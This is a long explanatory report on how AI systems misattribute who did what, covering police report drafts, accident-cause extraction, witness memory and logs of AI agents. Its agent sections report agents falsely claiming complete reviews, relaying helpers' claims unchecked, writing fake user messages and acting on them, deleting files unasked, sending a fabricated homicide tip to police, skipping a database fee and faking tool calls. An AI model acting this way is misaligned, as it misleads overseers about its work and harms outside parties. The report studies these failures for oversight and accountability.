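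Some tools also analyse the video, which should in principle show who used the handcuffs. But a model must first detect the handcuffing, and models aren't yet reliable at that. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in one case out of four, models couldn't identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun.

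### Four drafts that went wrong

The most famous error comes from Heber City, Utah, where an AI draft said that an officer had turned into a frog. In January 2026 the police explained that Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, and the software had treated the film's dialogue as part of the incident. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) says that the television station FOX 13 traced the draft to Draft One, which Heber City was testing alongside a rival product. The department kept using AI but added more review.

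The draft misattributed a cartoon character's fate to a police officer. The microphone records voices from a television as well as voices in the room, and a plain transcript doesn't distinguish them. SmarterArticles calls this the safest error the technology can make because nobody would believe it. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have attributed an actor's threat to a suspect, and an officer could have signed it.

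Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes a second example, from a 2024 memo by prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle. The memo mentioned a draft that placed an officer at the scene who had not been there. This error is far more dangerous than the frog because the officer exists and officers do attend incidents, so only someone who knew who was on duty would notice. If the draft had also attributed an action to that officer, it would have hidden who really did it.

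In October 2026 Australia's ABC News reported on police who tested Draft One on a past case. Fradella and White say that the draft described someone with a hidden firearm as having "previously made threats" against a woman's life. According to the reviewing officer, the woman said in the recording that there had been "no threats or anything like that". The draft named the right person but attributed to them threats the woman had denied, dropping the word "no" much as the news software in the previous section on causes dropped "failed". Outside a test, an invented threat could support a more serious charge.

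The fourth report concerns Form One, another Axon product for writing reports. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes a Forbes article about police in Lafayette, who found inaccuracies and wrong names in Form One's drafts. As in the basketball reports, a wrong name will often be a misattribution.

Four examples can't show how often such errors happen, and the frog is probably the least useful for judging that, because it became news for being funny. The other three are closer to what a prosecutor should worry about, and in each of them someone knew enough, or had the recording, to catch the error.

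### No count of role errors

Researchers have measured more carefully whether AI drafts save time than whether they correctly record who did what. In a trial published in 2024, which Fradella and White describe, Adams, Barter and colleagues compared 755 reports by 85 officers and found that AI didn't make officers faster. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, came to a similar conclusion. According to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025), they tried Axon's Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it, although Axon had advertised that it would halve the time officers spend on reports.

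A draft saves an officer the most time when the officer barely checks it, which also makes errors easier to miss. To find an error in who did what, the officer has to remember each act or replay the recording, and either can take as long as writing the sentence from scratch. In a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of some reports themselves. That could mean the drafts were very good, or that officers changed too little.

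In another study, which the ACLU discusses, 92 senior officers judged the quality of reports. Experienced officers can tell whether a report is clear and covers what a prosecutor needs. But unless they compare it with the recording, they can't tell whether Cole or Reyes used the handcuffs, because both versions read equally well.

According to *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI that analyses police recordings, two American departments used a tool that works on camera audio without anyone having assessed its accuracy. ABC 10 News' *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments adopting such tools, and on 2 December 2026 The Independent called AI police reports "a growing concern as use by departments expands".

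As of December 2026, nobody has published a count of role errors in AI drafts of police reports. A useful count would need three texts for each incident: the first draft, the report the officer filed, and a list of who did what, made from the recording. Checking the draft against the list would show how often the software gets a role wrong, and checking the filed report would show how many of those errors the officer removed and how many the officer added. Researchers would also need reports that officers wrote without AI for comparison, since people confuse roles too.

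Until recently, even the AI's original draft was often missing. The digital rights group EFF found that Draft One saved neither its draft nor the edited versions. In Aurora, Colorado, a police spokesman told Westword that officers typically copy the draft into a Word document, revise it there, and then move it to the records system. If a defence lawyer later asks why the report says that a man swung first, nobody can establish whether the claim came from the officer or the software.

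An Axon manager compared not saving Draft One's original text to an officer using a word processor without saving every version. In a longer account of its investigation, EFF replies that a word processor involves only one author. With Draft One, the company's software writes one text and the officer turns it into another, so EFF argues that the department should keep both. EFF has the better argument because a word processor, unlike Draft One, doesn't add its own claims about events, such as who swung first.

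A California law called SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires a police report to disclose that AI wrote all or part of it, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings it worked from. The law therefore preserves what researchers and defence lawyers would need to compare the two versions, though it doesn't require anyone to do so.

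### Causes in construction accident reports

Accident investigators have a different use for language models. They want software to extract the causes of accidents from large collections of human-written reports so that they can look for patterns. *ConstructCIE* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) tested how well models do this with 530 accident summaries from OSHA, the American workplace safety agency.

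Two experts in construction safety marked the passages in each summary that explain the accident and sorted them into categories, such as equipment, site conditions, management and workers' behaviour. In one summary, a worker was riding in the back of a van when loose tools struck and paralysed him. The experts classified "van was not equipped with rear seats and safety belts" as a problem with protective equipment and "unsecured work tools" as a problem with work equipment.

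The models had to find the same passages. Their scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's passages that are right ($P$) with the share of the experts' passages that it found ($R$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored up to 98% on naming the type of accident but was much less accurate at identifying passages as evidence. With 30 worked examples in the prompt, it averaged 76% when a passage only had to contain the experts' keywords and 48% when the passage had to match theirs exactly. The exact-match score was 21% with no examples and 40% with five.

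The researchers also categorized every passage that failed the exact test. The table shows each category's share for the two largest models when they extracted all the causes together.

| What the model extracted | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| A passage from the report that the experts had not marked | 49.6% | 33.3% |
| The right passage with too much text | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| Only part of the right passage | 19.4% | 20.6% |
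| The right passage in the wrong category | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Text that isn't in the report | 2.4% | 14.9% |
| Several passages merged into one | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Few of the Qwen model's errors were invented passages. Half were real passages that the experts didn't consider evidence of a cause, which fits the earlier finding that models identify causes in many passages where people don't. Another two fifths were the right passages with the wrong boundaries. Some boundary errors are trivial, but others can cut out the person responsible. If a report said "the foreman removed the guard from the saw" and a model kept only "the guard from the saw", the analysis would leave out the foreman.

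Putting a passage in the wrong category can change who gets the blame. For example, the behaviour category separates inattention from breaking safety rules, so a model that files "he was looking at his phone" under broken rules records a lapse as an offence. Such errors were more common when the model looked for one category at a time, and rose to 17.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

None of the six kinds of error is a role error as such, and two of the three ways of scoring could miss one. Take an invented passage, "the foreman told the worker to remove the guard", and a retelling in which the worker tells the foreman to remove it. The retelling contains all the same keywords, so it would pass the keyword test. The looser text-matching test accepts any passage with a similarity of at least 0.8, which it calculates as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both passages.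 For these two, that comes to

$$\frac{2 \times 40}{47 + 47} \approx 0.85$$

Again, only the exact test rejects the role swap. This probably had little effect on scores for the Qwen models, which copied nearly everything from the reports. It would matter a lot if someone used the same tests on summaries, where a model writes its own sentences.

The reports also limit what any model can find. The experts found causes in workers' behaviour in 41.5% of the summaries and in management in only 6.4%. This is probably because investigators describe what they can see at the site, such as a worker without a harness, and less often find out who decided not to buy harnesses, though it may be that managers rarely contributed. In the van accident, the report doesn't say who left the tools loose or who sent the workers off in a van without seats. A model could summarise thousands of such reports faithfully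 and still give the impression that accidents are mostly the workers' fault.

The results come from openly available models with at most 70 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. The 530 reports were also relatively easy, because the researchers kept only those that explicitly described both the circumstances and the causes.

### People who saw the event

Police departments rely on the officer to catch errors in a draft. "Every report is still 100 percent the responsibility of each officer who authors it," a spokeswoman for the Boulder police told Westword. The officer seems ideal for this because they were there, but the check only works if their memory stays independent of the draft, and there is good evidence that it often doesn't.

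Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's memories of an event can change when they later read or hear something false about it. They call this the misinformation effect. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues review the research in *The history of an idea*. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether AI summaries have the same effect.

The researchers first examined errors in AI summaries. They used two nearly identical 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. They asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries and collected 20. All 20 contained errors, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) also reports these results.

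Those 19 summaries omitted the collision as well as the actor, and the collision was the only thing in the clip that an insurer or a court would care about. The systems worked from video, so they may have failed to recognise the collision, as the models in the Princeton research failed to recognise handcuffing. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would omit a collision that a written source describes.

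In the second part, 328 adults watched a clip and read an AI summary of it a day or two later. Some read an accurate summary, and others read one that contained misleading information. Everyone then took a memory test about the clip itself.

| Summary | Accuracy on the memory test |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 84% |
| Misleading | 45% |

That is a gap of 39 percentage points, according to the figures in Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Eyewitnesses were wrong more often than right after reading a misleading summary.

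Part of the gap may come from the accurate summary helping people remember. Loftus and colleagues note that accurate information after an event can improve people's memory of it, so some of the people who scored 84% may have forgotten a detail and relearned it from the summary. A third group that read no summary would show how much of the gap comes from the false information and how much from the accurate summary.

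The experiment also probably didn't test role errors. The misleading details seem to have concerned whatever differs between the two clips, and the car hits the pedestrian in both. Who hit whom may be easier to remember than a detail of the junction, because it is central to the event, so a swapped role might be easier to notice than a wrong detail. But in a fight with six people, a witness may have half forgotten who threw the second punch.

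Police officers also differ from the participants in ways that should help them. They take part in the event instead of watching an animation, they can usually read the draft much sooner than a day later, and they can replay the recording. But an officer may attend several similar incidents in one shift and remember each only vaguely.

In an experiment closer to police work, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report with false details. The team reports in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), that such errors can distort both people's memory of an incident and their view of it. Two safeguards gave partial protection. One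 was actively reviewing the report, which departments already ask officers to do.

This finding concerns the kind of case in which roles matter most, since police called to a violent couple have to work out who attacked whom. It also doesn't depend on a film of a car crash. But the participants had only read about the incident, and someone who was there should be harder to mislead.

Writing an account together with a model carries a similar risk. Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people watch a clip of a robbery and write witness statements with GPT, and found that writing with GPT affected what they believed had happened. Tools that interview the officer could do the same through their questions. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot that asked witnesses misleading questions gave them more false memories. The paper gives the example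 of a chatbot asking about a gun when the criminal had a knife. The researchers made their chatbot misleading on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often a police tool would ask such questions.

### Checking a draft against something else

An officer who writes down who did what before opening the AI draft has a record that the draft can't influence. The notes could be as short as "Cole cuffed him, I read him his rights". If the draft contradicts the notes, the officer knows that one of the two is wrong and can check the recording. The ACLU's claim that problems such as the contamination of officers' memories are "not even theoretically solvable" therefore seems too strong.

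Writing a few lines of notes before reading the draft takes some of the time the software is supposed to save, but it is quicker than writing a full report. The notes also record silent acts that the microphone missed. They would be much less useful if written after reading the draft, because by then the officer may remember the draft's version of events.

Notes don't help with things the officer never saw, or with an officer who would rather leave an error in place. If a draft says that a man lunged at Reyes when Reyes had grabbed him first, Reyes has a reason to accept it, and can do so without lying, just by leaving the software's sentence uncorrected. For any act that decides who is to blame, it would be safer for somebody else to check the draft against the recording.

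The people a report describes could also check the lines about themselves, and a hospital can easily ask its staff to do this before it closes an inquiry. Lim would notice the sentence "Lim misread the prescription" and could point to the pharmacy's records. The records matter because Lim has an interest in the answer. A suspect in a police case has just as much reason to look for role errors, but usually sees the report much later, if at all, when a lawyer is already using it to discuss a plea.

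## Records of what AI agents did

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running programs or filling in web forms. The log of its work can run to more than a hundred steps, so most people read a shorter account. The agent writes a closing report when it finishes. Another model may summarise the session for a supervisor or for the next agent to take over the work. If something goes wrong, the company that runs the agent may write an incident report for its managers, customers or a regulator.

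All of these records have to keep several parties apart:

- The user asks for the work.
- The operator sets the agent up and decides what it may do.
- The main agent receives the user's request and plans the work.
- Helper agents, often called subagents, do parts of the work on the main agent's instructions.
- Tools are programs that carry out commands, such as deleting a file, and return the results.
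- Outside websites supply text that the agents read, and receive what the agents send.

Text from all these parties ends up in the same log. "Delete the old version" could be an order from the user, a suggestion from the main agent or a line on a web page, and a reader can't tell which from the words alone.

### A deleted file

Suppose Nair, who leads the hospital's inquiry into Mr Osei's overdose, uses an agent to organise the files. The session log is short.

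| Time | Party | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Nair | Asks the main agent to sort the files by date and list any duplicates |
| 10:03 | Main agent | Tells Helper 1 to sort the files and Helper 2 to list the duplicates |
| 10:05 | Helper 2 | Notes that two copies of the pharmacy's dispatch record look the same |
| 10:06 | Helper 2 | Orders the file tool to delete the older copy |
| 10:06 | File tool | Deletes the older copy and confirms it |
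| 10:08 | Helper 2 | Tells the main agent that it has dealt with the duplicates |

Nobody told Helper 2 to delete anything. A summary could hide that in at least three ways.

| Error | Summary |
|---|---|
| Blame moved to the user | "Nair deleted a copy of the dispatch record while sorting the files." |
| Actor omission | "A copy of the dispatch record was deleted while the files were being sorted." |
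| Unapproved act described as requested | "As Nair requested, Helper 2 removed a duplicate of the dispatch record." |

Blaming Nair is a misattribution, but the folder's history may seem to confirm it. If the agents work through Nair's account, the history will probably list Nair as the person who deleted the file. The version that doesn't say who or what deleted the file is true, but Nair can't tell from it whether a colleague, an agent or a storage fault was responsible.

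The error in the last summary is probably the hardest to catch. The agent, act and file are right, and only "As Nair requested" is false. A reader can find the error only by comparing the deletion with the instruction behind it, which can change as agents pass it on. If the main agent had told Helper 2 to "clear up" the duplicates, the main agent would have introduced the mistake. A faithful summary therefore needs both the act and the instruction: "Helper 2 deleted the older copy of the dispatch record, although Nair and the main agent had asked only for a list of duplicates."

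### Whether agents report their own work correctly

The main agent would write its closing report from Helper 2's message, which doesn't mention a deletion. Anthropic acknowledges that its model Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) quote that admission in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* and test how far users can trust closing reports.

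Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models folders of files to review. Tasks included checking a billing service's code for security problems and vetting a set of mathematical proofs. Every folder was small enough for the model to read in full. They prompted the agent to report how it had scoped its review, and used the logs to check which files it had opened. They leniently counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent. When an agent had missed files, a model judge decided whether the agent's report disclosed the gap, omitted it or falsely claimed a complete review.

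| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

The percentages are shares of all runs. When a review was incomplete, agents falsely reported it as complete about half the time and admitted the gap only a fifth of the time. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

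These rates are high partly because the researchers designed the tasks so that a thorough review would take a lot of work. They did this because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all work by agents.

If an agent writes in its closing report that it read a file nobody opened, the error is an invention rather than a misattribution. The test also can't show whether agents confuse their own work with their helpers', because Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened whether the agent or a helper had opened it.

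To test how helpers affect the accuracy of the final report, a further 1,200 runs required six Claude and GPT models either to use helpers or to work alone. Agents with helpers more often opened every file. But when a review with helpers was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, didn't disclose the gap. For the Claude models, that share was higher with helpers than without. One likely reason is that the main agent relies mostly on its helpers' own messages to learn what they did.

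Users describe the same problem outside tests. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts failures that users reported, and in 679 cases (10.3%) the agent had misreported its own actions. One agent told a user that it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one. Misreports about the agent's surroundings (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) and its references (0.8%) were less common. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misbehaviour. Both the 10.3% and the 22.58% are shares of failures, and users can report only the errors they discover, so neither figure is the chance that a given closing report is wrong.

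### When an agent takes its own words for the user's

An agent can also be wrong about who gave an instruction. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent for the five worst typos in a draft article. The agent found five, then wrote itself a message: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It followed that instruction and published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer asked about it, the agent said the message came from Dwyer.

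Young, writing on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar fault in Claude Code when it worked alone for long periods, monitoring the training of other models. Between checks, it wrote itself messages under the heading that normally marks a human's turn, and then acted on them. For example, it changed how it monitored the training after writing itself instructions to do so.

Two faults could explain what Dwyer and Young saw. A chatbot's model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show whose turn begins where, and it continues that text. A reply from the user is often a likely continuation, so if the surrounding software doesn't stop the model at the end of its own turn, the model can write a reply for the user, and the log can record it as the user's. The software could also put the wrong label on a message that the model wrote as its own.

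Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, argues that people wrongly dismiss this error as ordinary hallucination or blame the user for giving the agent too many permissions. Dwyer has a point, since permission to publish is reasonable for an agent that helps write articles. The agent failed by treating its own sentence as the order to publish.

A mislabeled message in the log is worse than a bad summary for anyone who relies on the log. If the log labels the agent's message as the user's, a faithful summary will include the false claim that the user approved publication, and anyone who checks the summary against the log will find that they match. Only a separate record of what the user typed would reveal the mistake.

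Agents also make the opposite error, presenting a user's idea as their own. *XYEval* (2026) gave agents misleading advice from a user and found that they often adopted it, writing "I think" where "the user suggested" would have been accurate. Such first-person claims more than doubled when the prompt contained misleading advice. A record of that session would blame the agent for the user's bad idea.

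Agents can also confuse their own assignments with each other's, at least in an unusual design. Most agents exchange written messages, but in *Mine or Yours?* (2026) one model received a direct link to another's internal memory. Without the link, the receiving model never gave its partner's assignment as its own. With the link and equal weight on the two memories, it did so in about 49% of answers, roughly the rate expected if it chose between the assignments at random. When the partner's memory had double weight, the rate rose to 96% for a Qwen model and 85% for a Llama model.

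### Finding the agent responsible for a failure

When a team of agents fails at a task, its developers want to know which agent made the mistake and where. Researchers call finding this out failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to set it as a task for language models. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures by 127 teams of agents that were trying to answer questions by searching the web and reading files. Software generated 126 of the teams, and people designed the other, Magentic-One, which has five specialised agents.

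Most failed runs contain several mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues had to define which one counts. They write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $Z(\tau) = 0$ if it succeeds. Now imagine replacing what agent $i$ did at step $t$ with a correct action and letting the rest of the run follow from that, which gives a new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The original action is a decisive error if the change turns failure into success:

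$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts. This rule is sensible for deciding what to repair but a poor way to assign blame. In the hospital story, correcting any one of Brandt's misreading, Dr Hale's order or Lim's injection would have prevented the overdose. Under the rule, Brandt would be blamed because the misreading came first, even though Dr Hale overrode a warning.

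Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. The table shows how often it was right when it wasn't given the correct answer to the team's question.

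| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Halving the log | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

GPT-4o named the right agent about half the time when it read the whole log. On the generated teams, it was worse than chance at finding the step with every method. The best results, averaged over both kinds of team and over tests with and without the correct answer, were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, each from a different method. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 weren't consistently better.

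### Why the step is harder to find than the agent

Part of the reason is simply the number of options. Magentic-One has five agents, but its logs have between 5 and 130 steps.

A judge can also name the right agent for the wrong reason. Given the whole Magentic-One log, GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.4% of cases but the step with the decisive error in only 3.5%. So at most about one in fifteen of its correct agent names came with the correct step. Some agents also cause more failures than others, so naming one of them is a good guess. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors overall. That helps a developer decide which agent to improve, but it doesn't explain what went wrong in a particular incident.

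The step is also hard to find because the damage often appears later than the mistake, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. For example, one agent may copy a wrong price from a website, another may add it to a total ten steps later, and only the total looks wrong. To find the decisive error, a judge has to trace the price back and work out what would have happened with the right one.

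In long logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods' accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero. When any answer within five steps of the right one counted as correct, the score for reading the whole log rose to 43%, so the judge often got close. In an incident report, though, an error of five steps can confuse the agent that gave an order with the agent that carried it out.

A combined method did better on Magentic-One. GPT-4o first read the whole log to name an agent, then checked that agent's steps one by one. The method found the right step 12.3% of the time but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

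### How the question changed in 2026

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably score higher on the same logs. But some later work has changed what counts as a correct answer, so higher scores may not measure the same thing.

When no single correction would have made the run succeed, *DCFA* (2026) picks the error whose correction would have reduced the failure most. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run often has several reasonable explanations, because people differ about what the right strategy was. It asks for a list of steps that could plausibly explain the failure, each with a reason, and compares that list with the judgements of human experts. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, also allows answers that name several agents or a whole chain of causes.

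Researchers' instructions to model judges have also become more specific. *VerifyMAS* (2026) tells the judge not to name an agent merely because the log mentions it near the error. This is sensible because a similar association may have led a model to present a court reporter as a culprit. The judge should also leave out agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own actions contributed to the failure. It may name several agents, or none if the evidence is too weak. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) still requires the judge to name a single agent and step, but the judge must first consider whether the error began at that step or earlier, whether the planning agent kept repeating a failed approach, and whether bad data had spread from one agent to another.

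In an incident report, a list of contributors with the evidence for each is usually better than one name. "Helper 2" is a good answer in the deleted-file example. But if the main agent had given a vague instruction and the operator had allowed helpers to delete files, naming only Helper 2 would leave out two decisions that someone should change.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The owner of a website that an agent has visited starts with less information than the agent's developers. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 695 incidents and finds that in 88 of them (13%), it was unclear that the user was dealing with an AI or what role the AI had. In 63 of those, the agents had little autonomy, and the confusion mostly came from what they claimed about themselves in conversation. The other 25 involved more autonomous agents, and in some of these, people took the agent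 for a human participant or couldn't tell whose authority it was acting on.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) made a case of this kind public on 9 October 2026. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. The most detailed account is Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The first-person tip included "I recall seeing someone matching the description", though the website gave no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

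Nothing in the tip showed that a model had written it. The police objected to an AI system presenting invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

It is harder to decide whether anyone had permitted the tip. In an automated test, Anthropic had told the model to think up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and perform them. The instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms. Several short summaries of this event would be wrong or incomplete:

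| Summary | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Anthropic told Claude to send the police a false tip." | Anthropic gave a general task, and the model chose the form and invented the tip. |
| "Claude ignored an order not to submit forms." | There was no such order. |
| "The police received a false tip during a test." | It omits the actor. |
| "Anthropic waited two months to tell the police." | Anthropic didn't know about the tip for most of that time. |

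The police complained of a two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" the false tip. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine or ten days later. Most of the delay therefore came from failing to notice the tip, which needs a different remedy from keeping quiet about it.

Permission was clearer in other cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos 5, working on an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. A careless summary could easily say that the researcher avoided the fee, but asking for statistics isn't asking the model to avoid the fee.

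Anthropic found most of these cases by searching the logs of past runs, in a review that began in July. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of logs reviewed or the share of runs affected. The report also leaves out most of the organisations' names, at their request and to protect their systems. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Anthropic's account of who did what, although Anthropic operated the agents.

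### Honest error and deception

An agent can write a false closing report without lying. It may have lost track of what it did or trusted a helper's mistaken message. Training may also have taught it to write reports that look finished. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI traced false claims by its model o3 about its own actions to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. They also suggest that a model might learn to claim completion because, during training, it always did the work it reported, so nothing in that training would distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it.

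For this reason, researchers often define a false report without referring to intent. *MCAIR* (2026) uses two yes-or-no judgements. One, $\phi_{\text{exec}}$, is 1 if the log supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task. The other, $\phi_{\text{report}}$, is 1 if the closing report claims or strongly implies that it did. A report is unfaithful when

$$\phi_{\text{exec}} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi_{\text{report}} = 1$$

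Under the definition, this is a mismatch between two texts, not evidence of intentional deception. Incident reports would be better if they followed the definition, stating what the agent reported and what the log shows, and addressed the motive separately.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. It said the models appeared to have done so because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they had often written in their reasoning. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic said it now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. It also regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude had said. In July, Anthropic had presented the models' own claims as a finding, which is viewpoint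 distortion, here in a company's account of its own models.

The revision could reflect deceit, confusion or biased reasoning, and reading the log isn't enough to tell which. *Why did my model do that?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that investigators need good methods to "incriminate or exonerate a model" after a suspicious action. Its researchers practised on cases in which models cheated or deceived somebody and several motives were plausible.

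Investigators sometimes have stronger evidence of deception than a false sentence. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, and the agents had expected a scorer to inspect those logs. An incident report should mention such evidence, because it also means readers can't assume the log itself is accurate.

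In the case of the police tip, however, Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it said its view may change. This is compatible with the police's complaint, because the tip was false and seemed to come from a witness, whatever the model's reason for writing it.

### What reporting rules ask about causes

The European Union's AI Act makes the duty to report an incident depend partly on its cause. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must tell the authorities about a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". In any case, it must report within 15 days of learning about the incident, or sooner for deaths and some other cases. Serious incidents include those in which the system directly or indirectly led to a death,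 serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

A role error can hide that causal link. Suppose an AI system ranks emergency calls and gives a heart attack a low priority. A dispatcher follows the ranking, and the patient dies before the ambulance arrives. If a summary reads "The dispatcher gave the call a low priority", the death seems to result from the dispatcher's mistake, and the provider may never learn that it has an incident to report. The word "indirectly" matters here because a person acted between the system's mistake and the death. Until the provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 also prohibits it from altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

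The Act applies to providers that put systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the marked-up text of the law in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same 2027 date. Article 73 is in a different chapter, whose original start date was 2 August 2026, so one could argue that it already applies. But the duty it creates covers only high-risk systems, so it can have little practical effect until the rules that define those systems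 apply.

Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August 2026, after practice versions of the site failed to load. In response, the White House's AI task force demanded that companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents. Whether behaviour is unauthorised depends on permission rather than cause, so a company can judge this only if its records show what the user and the operator allowed. Even a perfect log might not settle whether the police tip was unauthorised, because the instructions neither asked for it nor prohibited it.

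## Detecting and preventing these errors

People and companies generate far more summaries than anyone can check by hand, so researchers have tried to automate the checking. The simplest method counts the words that two texts share. ROUGE-1, a standard measure, counts shared single words, usually between a summary and one that a person wrote. It can't detect a role swap because it ignores word order, so "the doctor warned the nurse" gets a perfect score when compared with the source "the nurse warned the doctor".

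| Retelling | Words | Words shared with the source | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor warned the nurse" (role swap) | 5 | 5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.00 |
| "The doctor got a warning from the nurse" (correct) | 8 | 4 | 4/8 | 4/5 | 0.62 |

Precision is the share of the retelling's words that also occur in the source, and recall is the share of the source's words that also occur in the retelling. ROUGE-1 combines them in the F1 score. For the correct sentence, that gives

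$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 + 0.8} \approx 0.62$$

Some versions treat "warned" and "warning" as the same word, which raises the correct sentence's score to 0.77, still well below that of the swapped sentence. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, so word order affects it, but it gives the swapped sentence 0.75 and the correct sentence only 0.36.

### Asking questions about both texts

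A better method generates questions from the summary, has a model answer them from the source, and compares those answers with the summary's. If a summary contains "the doctor warned the nurse", one question might be "Who warned the nurse?" The summary's answer is the doctor, but nobody warns the nurse in the source, so the summary should fail the check.

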